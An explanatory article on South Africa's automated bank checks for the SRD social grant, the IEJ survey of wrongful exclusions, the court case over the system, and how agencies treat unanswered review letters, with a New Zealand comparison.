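According to Business Day, Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that campaigns for a basic income, told a webinar that 54% of exclusions based on bank checks were wrong. The figure appears to come from the institute's survey, which *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

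The researchers surveyed 900 people, most of them reached through Facebook. All were below the poverty line the study used, about R1,558 a month, and had missed the grant in at least one of three months from December 2023. Respondents reported their own income and support, and the researchers compared the answers with the official limit. On average, 76% were eligible in any one month.

The study reports that 71% of refusals cited other income, but only 24% of respondents had income over the limit. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because the percentages are shares of different groups. The numbers of people are almost equal, at about 220 income refusals a month and 217 respondents over the limit.

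According to the study, SASSA had approved about 58 of those 217 people anyway. Even if it refused all the other 159 because of their income, at least 61 of the 220 refusals (28%) were of people the survey judged eligible. The true share in the sample could well be 54%.

The 54% figure can't be applied to the whole country because the survey left out everyone above the poverty line. It therefore missed the bank-check refusals most likely to be correct, such as those of people with full-time salaries. The researchers also accepted people's reported incomes without checking them. Among the applicants they judged eligible in all three months but SASSA never approved, about 40% had answered at least one of SASSA's own questions in a way that suggested they were ineligible. The researchers blame unclear questions, though some respondents may have understated their income.

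Respondents' descriptions of their deposits help explain the errors. Of 230 payments they described, 109 were one-off gifts to help with living costs, many perhaps from someone in the same home, and 51 were for another person. Only 31 were for work. One woman's mother sewed clothes for church members and received the money in her daughter's account. The bank had recorded the right amount in the right account, but the money wasn't the daughter's. The American rule on access to funds would have required somebody to ask whose it was.

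The check also misses cash wages, which never reach the bank. One respondent's answer suggested that his employer usually paid him in cash. The software can therefore refuse someone who borrowed money for food and approve someone with a paid job.

SASSA acknowledged early on that the software couldn't distinguish income from other deposits, but it considers bank checks more accurate, cheaper and more efficient than the alternatives. With 17 million applications to assess each month, it could hardly have officers read every bank statement, but they could read explanations from people who appeal. At ten minutes each, 10 million appeals would take about 1,000 full-time staff. At R400,000 a year each, the staff would cost R400 million, a little over 1% of the grant's 2024/25 budget, and paying the people who won their appeals would cost far more.

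### The High Court ruling and the appeal

The budget was central to the case that the IEJ and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought against the government. Researchers estimated that 16 to 17 million people qualified, but the Treasury had funded grants for about 8.5 million. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found that officials had stayed within budget "by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

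The court held that the online-only application, the bank checks and the flawed database checks were unlawful. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* reports that it also ruled against an appeals process that repeats the same checks. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

The ruling doesn't outlaw automated decisions in general. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as a reason to monitor them. A system that used a bank check to raise a question, then gave the person a chance to explain the deposit, would differ from the one the court examined.

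The government appealed, and the Treasury argues that the government couldn't afford to comply, according to Howson in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*. The cost is a reason for parliament to debate who should qualify, but it doesn't justify counting a loan as income. A government that can afford only half the grants could openly change the conditions instead.

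The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. In late November, officials told parliament that they could not finalise a permanent income support policy until the court ruled, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and about 8 million people receive it.

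### When silence becomes a finding

South Africa has expanded checks on its other grants, which go to pensioners, disabled people and families with children. The Treasury made SASSA's 2025/26 funding conditional on better income checks and more frequent reviews. Sowetan (2026) reports that comparisons with bank and credit bureau records had flagged 291,581 people for review by December 2025.

SASSA has a legal duty to review grants, and recipients have a duty to report changes. According to GroundUp's *SASSA suspends 70,000 grant payments in crackdown*, SASSA gives people a month to complete a review after it notifies them. But some never receive the notice or can't pay for the journey to an office. SAnews' *SASSA grant review saves government R44 million a month* reports that SASSA suspended about 70,000 grants because people had not completed their reviews. Howson told the webinar that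 incomplete reviews accounted for the vast majority of cancellations.

Officials have nevertheless presented the results as detection of error or fraud. In February 2026 the finance minister told parliament that better checks had identified nearly 35,000 grants as "incorrect or fraudulent". In GroundUp's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says*, Howson objects that fraud requires misrepresentation or deceit. If most cancellations followed missed reviews, SASSA had not established that those people were ineligible, let alone that they had lied.

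A new law in New Zealand required some welfare recipients to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development used automated systems to send the reminders, but officials had expected more people to answer online and fell behind with the paper forms. In 2026 the ministry wrongly suspended payments to some people whose replies it had not processed, the Otago Daily Times reports.

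The prime minister told parliament that processing delays had not led to wrongful cancellations. The social development minister first gave a similar answer, then said that delays had "possibly" cut some benefits. The missing replies were in the agency's own backlog. The ministry apologised and repaid the money, but it couldn't say how many people it had suspended or for how long, because the details were in individual files.

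Silence can still be weak evidence that someone is ineligible. People who have emigrated or know they no longer qualify have less reason to answer. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 flagged people, 300 of whom are ineligible. If 40% of the ineligible people and 10% of the eligible people ignore the letter, the agency will hear nothing from 120 ineligible people and 70 eligible ones, so 63% of those who don't reply are ineligible.

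If a fifth of the letters go to old addresses, the silent group grows to 156 ineligible people and 196 eligible ones, so most of the people who don't answer are entitled to their money. If the agency counts every closure as a detected case and catches all the ineligible people who do reply, the bad addresses raise its reported successes from 370 to 496, although only 300 people were ineligible.

None of these numbers measures fraud, because someone who left the country may ignore a letter whether they forgot to report leaving or planned to keep the money.

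An agency can't keep paying indefinitely after losing touch with a claimant, so it sometimes has to close a claim without learning the facts. It should first check its unopened post and try another way of reaching the person, such as a text message or a visit. If it closes the claim, it should record the reason as "no reply", separately from confirmed ineligibility and proven fraud. If the claimant later shows that she qualified all along, the agency should pay the arrears and subtract them from its reported savings.
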